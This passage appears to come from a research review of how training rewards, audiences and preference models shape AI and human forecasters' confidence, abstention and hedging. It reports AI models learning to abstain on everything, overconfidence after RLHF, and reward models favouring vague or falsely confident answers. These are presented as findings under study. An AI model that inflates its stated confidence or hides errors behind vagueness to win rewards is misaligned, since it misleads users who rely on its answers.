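A model that has stopped answering is unlikely to start again. If it abstains in all of its replies to a question, they all receive a reward of 0, so there is no better reply to reinforce. Developers often penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse how this KL penalty can fail as well. In a simplified setting where the model only chooses between answering and abstaining, the penalty's pull back toward the starting behaviour weakens as answers become rare. For a model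 that originally answered 98% of the time, the pull is about 90 times weaker when it answers one question in a thousand than when it answers half of them.

The same trap can keep a model from learning to abstain. On open-ended mathematics problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before training. Training gave it eight attempts at each problem, so it almost never gave the reply that the reward was meant to encourage. After training, 34% of its answers were wrong and it never abstained.

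The researchers got round this by first training the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. Random replacement teaches a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 26% wrong and got only 35% right, whereas the original model got about 50% right.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which caused overconfidence in the forecasting experiments, can also move the threshold for answering. Suppose training compares two replies, one that answers and one that abstains. The division makes the gap between their rewards the same size, whether the answer gained 1 point or lost 9. Training then favors answering whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so the threshold is 50% whatever penalty the developers chose. In larger groups, the effect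 depends on the group's size and on how much success rates vary between questions. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division, as did Mohamadi and colleagues in their puzzle experiments, so it can't explain why their models stopped answering.

### Getting closer to the threshold

One remedy is to start with a reward that favours the harder behaviour and tighten it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on their logic task. The safe option was to claim without proof that a conclusion followed, which always earned 0.6 points. A correct demonstration that the conclusion did not follow earned 0.83, but a failed one earned nothing. In three runs that used this reward from the start, the share of honest verdicts on problems where the conclusion did not follow fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. In three other runs, which started from a model first trained with a reward for valid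 proofs and demonstrations alone, the share never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%.

The same idea for abstention would mean starting with a penalty whose threshold is below the model's current accuracy, and raising the penalty only as accuracy rises. The researchers haven't tested the idea on abstention.

They also found that a model can keep information that it has stopped reporting. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. In ten runs where honest verdicts later collapsed, the classifier still ranked a random pair of problems correctly 92–99% of the time. If the same is true of models that abstain on everything, their abstentions are weak evidence about what information they hold.

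Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use this kind of internal information to apply the threshold outside the model's own training. While the model writes, a small added network uses the model's internal activity to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be right. When the estimate falls below the abstention bonus *b*, the system stops writing and abstains. The threshold equals *b* because wrong answers are not penalized. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the model, and they could show the estimated probability to the user.

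On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the language model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for earlier methods of choosing what to withhold. A version of Qwen2.5 went from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. But at 90% abstention, Phi-3 correctly answered only 6.4% of all the problems, so the system withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

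## What do audiences reward in forecasters, and how do forecasters respond?

A scoring rule is rarely human forecasters' only incentive. Audiences also decide whether to believe, hire or blame them. Experiments suggest that audiences readily accept a probability in place of a definite answer, but dislike advisors who sound unsure of themselves and often take high confidence as a sign of knowledge. Some of these pressures lead forecasters to exaggerate, while others lead them to make safer forecasts.

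### Confident advisors and uncertain advice

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer an overconfident advisor to a reasonably well calibrated one. The advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls the students thought they had made. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic.

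A preference for confident advisors can reward the worse forecaster. Suppose two advisors each pick the right direction for 7 stocks out of 10. One states 70% confidence in every pick, and the other states 95%. Their average Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.27, where lower is better, but a client who relies on the confidence heuristic will hire the second advisor.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the advisor's confidence from the certainty of the advice. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom predicted basketball or baseball results for a cash bonus. The researchers took the advice from betting markets, so it was always good. They varied confidence by having some advisors begin with "I am not sure, but", and they varied certainty by giving the advice as a flat prediction, a probability or a range. Chicago Booth Review's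 *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the example of a range of 197 to 217 total points.

The table shows how participants rated different wordings, as quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a post on an economics blog. The first four rows compare each wording with a flat prediction, such as "The Cubs will win". The last two show the effect of adding an opening phrase.

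| Wording | Effect on rating |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | No difference |
| "…will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower |
| "I am very confident that…" | Higher |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than flat predictions. In one of the final studies, they chose between two advisors, one who gave flat predictions and one who gave approximate chances. One of the advisors received 82.4% of the choices when giving chances and 16.2% when giving flat predictions, so more than four in five people chose whichever advisor gave chances.

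The exception was "probably," which people did penalize. A preference for numbers doesn't fully explain this, since they didn't penalize advisors for saying one team was "more likely" to win.

Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. Their results support this for flat predictions, but not for inflated probabilities. They mostly compared probabilities with flat statements, whereas Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones. Both sets of results are consistent with an audience that likes to be given a probability and prefers a high one. In a laboratory study from Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 paper, people's preference for uncertain advice over flat advice grew as the stated probability rose. An advisor who believes an event is 70% likely may therefore have no reason to say a flat "yes", but still have a reason to say "90%".

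*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) later tested whether people use uncertain advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In a typical study, people predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45 points. Some also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's. In 11 of the 12 studies, those who saw a range were more likely to choose the model's forecast, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. This is possibly because a range shows people when their own guess is implausible.

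These ranges came from past data, betting odds and published models, not from advisors with a reason to narrow them. Whether audiences would catch an advisor who narrowed a range probably depends on whether they get feedback on the advisor's accuracy. Gaertig and Simmons note in their review of earlier research that people prefer overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily check the advisors' accuracy.

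Audiences also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless certainty seemed justified in the situation. People who did poorly saw it as a sign of expertise. Advisors who varied their confidence from one prediction to the next also seemed more expert, even if their average confidence was lower. Here audiences reward something like sharpness, since an advisor who gives every order the same 70% would look less expert than one who distinguishes between orders, although an advisor could also vary the numbers without knowing anything about the orders.

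### Narrow ranges that miss

Suppose one advisor predicts that the supplier's parts will arrive between day 1 and day 30 of the month, another predicts between day 11 and day 13, and the parts arrive on day 14. Only the first advisor was right, but many clients would find the second answer better. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings fitted a model in which error and width each make an estimate less attractive.

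One simple penalty of this kind is the distance between the truth and the middle of the range, divided by the range's width, plus the natural logarithm of the width. The wide range is 29 days across and its middle is 1.5 days from the truth, so its penalty is 0.05 + 3.37 = 3.42. The narrow range is 2 days across and its middle is 2 days from the truth, so its penalty is 1 + 0.69 = 1.69.

An advisor who wanted to please this audience would give ranges that usually miss. If the advisor's belief about the delivery date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 days, the range with the lowest expected penalty is about 4 days wide and contains the true date only 31% of the time. If the audience cared less about width, the best range would be wider.

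This offers a second explanation for the well-known finding that people give ranges too narrow for the confidence they claim. The usual explanation is that people are overconfident and really believe the truth lies within the range. In a follow-up paper, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that researchers should also consider how people communicate estimates to those who use them. A blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern similarly suggests that people guess narrowly because they want to be informative.

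Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) provide some evidence for the second explanation. They let people choose how precisely to answer questions. People who knew little often gave answers that were more precise than their confidence justified, because an answer they could be sure of would have been too coarse to be useful. They could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that was allowed, but a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward doesn't have this way out.

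### How people use an AI system's hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI system's wording affects people's reliance on it. In the study, 25 people saw 106 hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, almost as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

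Participants could judge only by the wording, so real users, who can also judge the answer itself, may respond less strongly. But the result for plain answers matters for models trained with the right-or-wrong reward. That reward favours a plain "yes" even at 55% confidence, and these participants would have read that "yes" as confident.

In a second experiment, people played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. Marvin was wrong half the time. In one group of 25 participants, it sounded confident only when it was right, and they made the right choice 97% of the time. In the other two groups, Marvin's wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and accurate after that.

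| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices, rounds 1–20 | Right choices, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers that sounded confident | 76% | 86% |
| Five correct answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The scoring suggests that participants did not rely too much on the overconfident Marvin in the early rounds, although Zhou and colleagues say they did. Two-thirds of Marvin's confident answers were right, so relying on all of them gained points on average. Someone who did so and looked up every hedged answer would have made the right choice in 15 of the 20 rounds (75%), about the same as participants did.

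The later rounds are better evidence of harm. Marvin's wording was now fully reliable, but participants who had seen overconfident answers early on still made the wrong choice 14% of the time, compared with 2% for those who had seen underconfident ones. The overconfident answers also seem to have made the meaning of hedges less clear, since participants relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, against 3% in the comparison condition. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones.

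The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and asked half of the questions in English. They multiplied the rate at which people relied on strongly confident wording by the share of a model's strongly confident answers that were wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

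| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on an error | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is a rough estimate, because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions.

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of the phrases it used to express confidence were weak. But Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so "I think" may be a weaker sign that the speaker has doubts. If that is the reason, users might also learn to ignore the hedges of a model that hedged almost every answer in English.

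### When a cautious AI helps its users

An AI system's stated confidence can also affect the judgments people later make without the system. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images with feedback, then judged 100 more and saw an AI system's prediction after each one. Finally, they took a test with neither feedback nor AI.

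The AI was about 94% accurate for every group, but each group saw its predictions in a different form. The first group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80% of which were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the first group became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, while the gap in the other groups barely changed. The cautious display made people more cautious overall but not noticeably better at telling the cells apart, since accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in all three groups. The added caution helped because they had started out classifying only about 70% of the cells correctly while giving extreme probabilities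 almost half the time.

Participants could win a $4 bonus on the final test, with a probability set by their Brier score, so honest reports gave even risk-averse people the best chance of winning. Two groups still gave probabilities that were far too extreme, probably by mistake rather than to score better. Extreme forecasts alone therefore don't show that a forecaster is responding to an incentive.

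Training on a proper score would not favour the display that helped these learners, since it would reward the AI for moving to the recalibrated probabilities. That display also may not be the best one for someone making a decision with the AI's help. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's advice was more extreme. They also say that their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's confidence. They tested one task in a single session, so it isn't clear how long the improvement lasts.

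### Contests for first place

Forecasters who want to beat one another have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two advisors believe that a delivery has a 70% chance of arriving on time. The firm pays each according to the Brier score and adds a bonus for whoever scores better. If both report 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the bonus. If one reports 71%, that advisor wins whenever the delivery is on time, so their chance of the bonus rises from 50% to 70%, while their expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0001. The other advisor then has a reason to report 72%.

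Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed a game of this type in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, and Witkowski and colleagues (2021) summarise the analysis in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two forecasters report on a single event, and each cares about both a proper score and being the better forecaster. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, and worked out how a client who knows about the rivalry can adjust the reports.

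When only first place matters, forecasters can do best by misreporting their beliefs. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers a contest between an informed forecaster who knows an event's true chance and an uninformed one who believes it is 50%. If the true chance is 70%, the informed forecaster does best by reporting 100%. The uninformed one does best by picking 0% or 100% at random, and wins 40% of the time.

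Monroe and colleagues show that honesty doesn't always win in the long run. Skill matters more over many events, but a forecaster who is far ahead can still gain by moving its forecasts toward a rival's. Suppose an advisor knows that each of ten deliveries has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and its only rival forecasts 50% for each. The advisor can honestly report 90% or lower its forecasts to 70%.

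| Report for each delivery | Expected Brier loss per delivery | Late deliveries needed to lose | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 4 or more | 4.1% |
| 70% | 0.13 | 5 or more | 0.7% |

The last column counts a tie as half a loss. The retreat makes the forecasts less accurate but protects the advisor against an unlucky run. Monroe and colleagues prove that near-honest forecasting by everyone is never stable in contests like this, however many events there are. With 32 or more events and beliefs of 90%, an advisor with nearly honest rivals does better by moving every forecast 20 percentage points towards theirs than by staying within about 4 points of its beliefs.

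Sports teams take long shots when they are behind and slow the game down when they are ahead. MacKay used the second strategy, forecasting cautiously while leading the football tournament described earlier. Monroe and colleagues also note that winners of real competitions have repeatedly exaggerated their probabilities. More encouragingly, they find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a chance of winning and each is unsure enough about what the other will report.

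A training method could create a similar contest among a single model's forecasts. Suppose a developer samples forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 99% that a delivery will arrive on time, keeps only the one with the best score and trains the model to imitate it. If the true chance is 70%, the developer keeps the 99% forecast seven times out of ten and the 60% forecast the other three, and never keeps the accurate one, even though the scoring rule is proper.

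### Reputation

Many professional forecasters compete for no explicit prize, but want clients to think they are well informed. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this desire can pull their forecasts towards what everyone already expects. Suppose public information suggests that an economy will grow by 2%, and a forecaster's equally reliable private analysis points to 4%. The best estimate is then 3%.

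1. If clients expect honesty, they can work backwards from a forecast of 3% and infer that the private analysis said 4%.
2. Once the growth figure comes out, clients will think more highly of forecasters whose private analysis was close to it. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so wants clients to believe that the analysis said 3%.
3. An honest forecaster whose analysis said 3% would have announced 2.5%, halfway between that and the public figure. The forecaster therefore announces 2.5%.

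Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no stable outcome then reveals the forecaster's full information. In one stable outcome, the forecaster says only whether the private analysis was above or below 2%. If the public estimate and the private analysis each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, clients should read these messages as forecasts of about 2.6% and 1.4%. Concern for reputation thus makes the forecasts vague but not biased, and their average squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a fully honest forecast and 1 for no forecast at all.

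The result depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Better forecasters have more reliable private information, so their honest forecasts differ more from public expectations. A forecaster who knows their own ability can therefore try to look talented by exaggerating.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a contest with a very large number of entrants and a prize for the most accurate forecast. In the growth example, a forecaster whose analysis points to 4% would announce about 3.2%, when the honest forecast is 3%. An unusual forecast is less likely to be right, but if it is right, the forecaster shares the prize with fewer people.

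The two theories predict different errors. If forecasters exaggerate, their high forecasts will tend to be too high and their low forecasts too low. If they shade their forecasts towards public expectations, the reverse will happen. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of professional forecasters that found strong signs of exaggeration. But forecasters who were overconfident in their own analysis would make the same errors, so the pattern doesn't prove that those in the studies were competing for attention.

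Evidence on careers is similarly indirect. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus and older fund managers invested more boldly. These findings fit the theory if people learn their own ability over time, but older professionals may also have less to lose from a bad year. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the reputation and contest models with a third motive, bias, and shows how to estimate such a model from data.

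### When one error draws more blame

Viewers may blame a forecaster more for failing to predict rain than for predicting rain that doesn't come. Suppose blame equals the Brier score, except that the penalty is four times as large when it rains. The forecast that minimizes expected blame is then 4*q*/(1 + 3*q*), where *q* is the probability of rain the forecaster actually believes.

| Belief in rain | Forecast with the least expected blame |
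|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% |

These forecasts all shift towards rain, but not every shift looks like hedging. Raising 5% to 17% makes the forecast less committed, while raising 50% to 80% makes it more committed.

Real rain forecasts show part of this pattern. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim examined 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The forecasts overstated the chance of rain overall, especially from April to September. But short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, whereas the simple blame model predicts that rain would follow an 80% forecast only half the time.

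Blame might still explain the bias if viewers complain mainly when it rains after a forecast low enough for them to leave their umbrellas at home. Bickel and Kim instead attribute the poor calibration of forecasts below 30% and above 90% to the channel's forecasting procedure. They also found that forecasts more than six days ahead avoided 50%, a number that viewers might take as a refusal to forecast.

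Intelligence analysts tend to forecast cautiously. In the 2014 paper *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated overall and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Most of the remaining miscalibration was underconfidence, meaning the analysts gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified. Still, few of their forecasts were near 50% (between 40% and 60%).

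The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Fear of being blamed for a confident mistake could explain the greater underconfidence on policy-relevant questions. The underconfidence on hard questions is harder to explain as an ordinary error of judgment, because people are usually overconfident on them. But Mandel and Barnes did not vary what the analysts stood to gain or lose, so we can't tell from their data whether fear of blame caused the caution. They later removed much of the underconfidence by adjusting the probabilities with a formula, so the analysts' caution had not destroyed the information in their forecasts.

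### What separates retreat from exaggeration

Exaggeration usually makes a forecaster's score more variable, so payoffs that reward a rare excellent score encourage it. Retreat makes the score steadier, so it is encouraged by payoffs that punish a rare terrible score. Audiences who can't check outcomes instead reward the stated confidence itself.

| Feature of the payoff | Likely response | Main evidence |
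|---|---|---|
| Only first place pays, and the forecaster is behind or level | Exaggeration | Theory, reports from real contests |
| Only first place pays, and the forecaster is far ahead | Retreat towards rivals | Theory, MacKay's tournament |
| The forecaster dislikes uncertain pay | Retreat towards 50% | Theory, some laboratory evidence |
| Clients infer skill, and the forecaster doesn't know their own | Retreat towards public expectations, or vagueness | Theory, indirect career data |
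| Clients infer skill, and the forecaster knows their own | Exaggeration | Theory, indirect career data |
| One kind of error draws more blame | A shift towards the event that would bring blame if missed | Theory, partial support from rain forecasts |
| Clients can't easily check accuracy | Higher stated confidence | Experiments on audiences |

A client can avoid several of these distortions by committing in advance to judge each forecast by the size of its own error. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honesty is then optimal even for a forecaster who cares about reputation. But the client has to know the outcome to measure the error, and people who compare two replies from an AI advisor often can't check either one.

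## Does training on preferences punish hedging or reward it?

Preference training can punish or reward hedging, because raters and reward models respond differently to different kinds of hedge. Reward models for text give lower scores to answers that openly express doubt. Yet reward models and AI judges often favour vague answers, and AI judges of image descriptions have favoured wording such as "appears to be". Some AI forecasters also give overly cautious probabilities, but the evidence that preference training causes this is weak.

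### From comparisons to a reward

Many questions that people ask an advisor have no answer key. Developers therefore show a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, two replies to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that reads a question and a reply and produces a single number, to predict these choices. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) state it in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, if two replies have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

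1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to win. The first reply wins 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher, and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but here it trains the reward model to predict which reply raters prefer, not whether the parts will arrive. If 60% of raters prefer "yes" to "probably", the loss is lowest when the reward for "yes" is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, however often the parts arrive.

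The next stage of training strongly amplifies that mild preference. A model that only maximises the reward will say "yes" every time, since "yes" always scores 0.41 more. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of "yes" over "probably" by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a model that started out saying the two equally often ends up saying "yes" about 98% of the time. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

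### When confidence pays

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows when raters' choices would favour commitment. Suppose a flat answer earns a style bonus *s* over an openly doubtful one, because it reads better. If the flat answer is wrong and the rater notices, it loses *L*. The rater notices errors with probability *d*, and the advisor's answer has probability *p* of being right. Committing then pays when

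*s* > (1 − *p*)*dL*.

The table uses a bonus of 0.2 and a loss of 1.

| Chance that the rater notices an error | Committing pays when confidence is |
|---|---|
| 100% | above 80% |
| 50% | above 60% |
| 25% | above 20% |
| below 20% | at any level |

A rater who can't check answers therefore rewards confidence even from an advisor that is almost certainly wrong. This is common. For example, someone comparing two replies about next week's delivery can't know which is right. If the rater instead likes caution for its own sake, *s* is negative and hedging earns a higher reward even when the advisor is 99% confident.

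A vague answer can score higher than either a flat answer or an openly doubtful one. Suppose the advisor is 70% confident and the rater notices 80% of specific errors. A flat answer earns 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.04 on average, and an openly doubtful one earns 0. A vague answer that sounds as assured as the flat one also gets the 0.2 bonus. If the rater notices only 10% of the errors in vague answers, it earns 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 on average. The same raters can therefore punish open doubt and reward vagueness.

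### Open doubt lowers the reward

Zhou and colleagues, whose experiments on user reliance were described earlier, also tested an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, where each reply was only an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and doubtful ones averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time.

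The raters' choices were far less lopsided. In the four datasets behind this reward model, one of them synthetic, expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, doubtful texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Even a 55–45 split would correspond to a reward gap of only 0.2. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because a hedge is a small part of a full reply but nearly all of a four-word opening. Still, the contrast suggests that raters' slight dislike of doubt can become a large penalty in a reward model.

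Raters didn't favour emphatic wording either. It was slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). The preference reward therefore pushes a model towards the plain "yes", which is also the best reply under the right-or-wrong reward. Zhou and colleagues' participants trusted a plain "yes" almost as much as an emphatic one.

Reward models also tend to favor replies that state high confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models. When they gave two copies of the same reply different numbers, one from 0 to 3 and the other from 7 to 10, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When they put the high number on the worse reply and the low number on the better one,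 the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than before.

These tests used older reward models, but newer ones show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a major reward-model benchmark. It compared answers beginning "The answer is…" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at scoring the correct answer higher fell by an average of 22.6%.

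Some of that penalty might be for length, since the doubtful version has more words and several newer reward models give long answers lower scores. But length can't explain the result for the oldest of the five, the same OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues tested, because it tends to score long answers higher and still gave the direct wrong answers higher scores.

Fein and colleagues say that an unbiased reward model that is competent at a task would rank a direct correct answer first, then a doubtful correct one, then a doubtful wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. That ranking would sensibly encourage an advisor to commit when it is confident and hedge when it is not. If directness adds *a* to the reward when the answer is right, doubt adds *b* when it is wrong, and *p* is the advisor's confidence that it is right, then a direct answer earns more reward on average when *pa*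 > (1 − *p*)*b*, or *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* were three times *a*, the advisor should drop the hedge only above 75% confidence. In the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, *b* was negative on average, so a direct answer earns more at any confidence.

### What happens to the trained models

If the reward penalises open doubt, models should express less of it after training. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models: a pretrained one, one trained on example replies, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward learned from people's preferences. When asked to show how certain they were, the first two used doubtful wording more often than emphatic wording, while the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 models changed in the same direction, but that comparison measured the combined effect of training on example replies and RLHF.

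The hedges that remained after training did signal lower accuracy. Across nine models from 2023, answers to multiple-choice questions were right 53% of the time when worded emphatically and 32% when worded doubtfully. But when the models weren't asked to express how certain they were, they used either kind of wording in only about 5% of replies.

Leng and colleagues found the same shift in stated confidence. Models trained only on example replies used much of the scale from 0 to 10, while versions trained on preferences gave mostly high numbers. When the researchers trained models themselves, standard preference training generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

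The best-known early case is GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on the model as finding that training after pretraining hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) checked whether this holds for six newer open models. They measured the probability each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice test, before and after all later training. The "after" columns use the normal chat format.

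| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

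Calibration worsened in all six. Most of the damage came from the training itself, and the chat format added a little more.

This result doesn't show that raters' dislike of doubt is responsible. Suppose a pretrained model gives A a 70% probability and B 30%, and those probabilities are correct. Any reward that favours the correct letter is highest on average if the model always writes A, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100% while the model's accuracy stays at 70%. The right-or-wrong reward would have the same effect. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a more general account by Xie and colleagues, in which imitating example text tends to keep confidence calibrated and maximising a reward tends to inflate it.

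Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The average calibration error rose from 0.39 before the later training to 0.61 after it. Since three of the four options are wrong, a model that gave every option 86% would also score 0.61. Part of the problem was that the trained models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the chat showed an answer as the model's own than when it showed the same answer as the user's.

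The philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF makes models produce what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, speech that is indifferent to truth, because it rewards them for satisfying raters and not for having evidence. The essay also shows why fixing a model's internal probabilities wouldn't be enough. A model could give 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70%, get 35 right, and still write "The answer is X" every time. Its calibration error would be zero, but readers would have no warning about the 15 mistakes.

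DeVilling explains why a reward from raters who can't check answers need not track truth, but offers no new data. The claim that raters reward confidence also goes further than Zhou and colleagues' counts support, since those raters slightly disliked doubt but did not favor emphasis.

### Vague answers can raise the reward

The vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied make claims without admitting any doubt, but the claims are too general to be wrong. For example, a specific answer to a question about the benefits of exercise might say that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague one says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health".

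The researchers took 100 questions, most of them written by people about research on language processing, and had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be vaguer. GPT-4o then rewrote the vague versions to be specific again, so that both answers in each pair had been through the same model. People judged each pair three times, and the majority judgment counted as the human preference. Four reward models preferred the vague version much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vagueness more than people did.

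Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. This corresponds to the low value of *d* in the illustration above. Their other results fit the idea that reward models exaggerate the patterns they learn. The researchers studied five features of answers, including length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

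The questions were technical and called for specific answers. A client with a less technical question might find a broad answer useful, so the size of the disagreement may not carry over to everyday advice.

### Qualified wording in image descriptions

AI judges can also reward explicit qualifiers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) analysed a large set of preferences about image descriptions, based on ratings by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The share of replies with at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% and 55.5%, so most of the gap came from hedged replies containing more hedges each.

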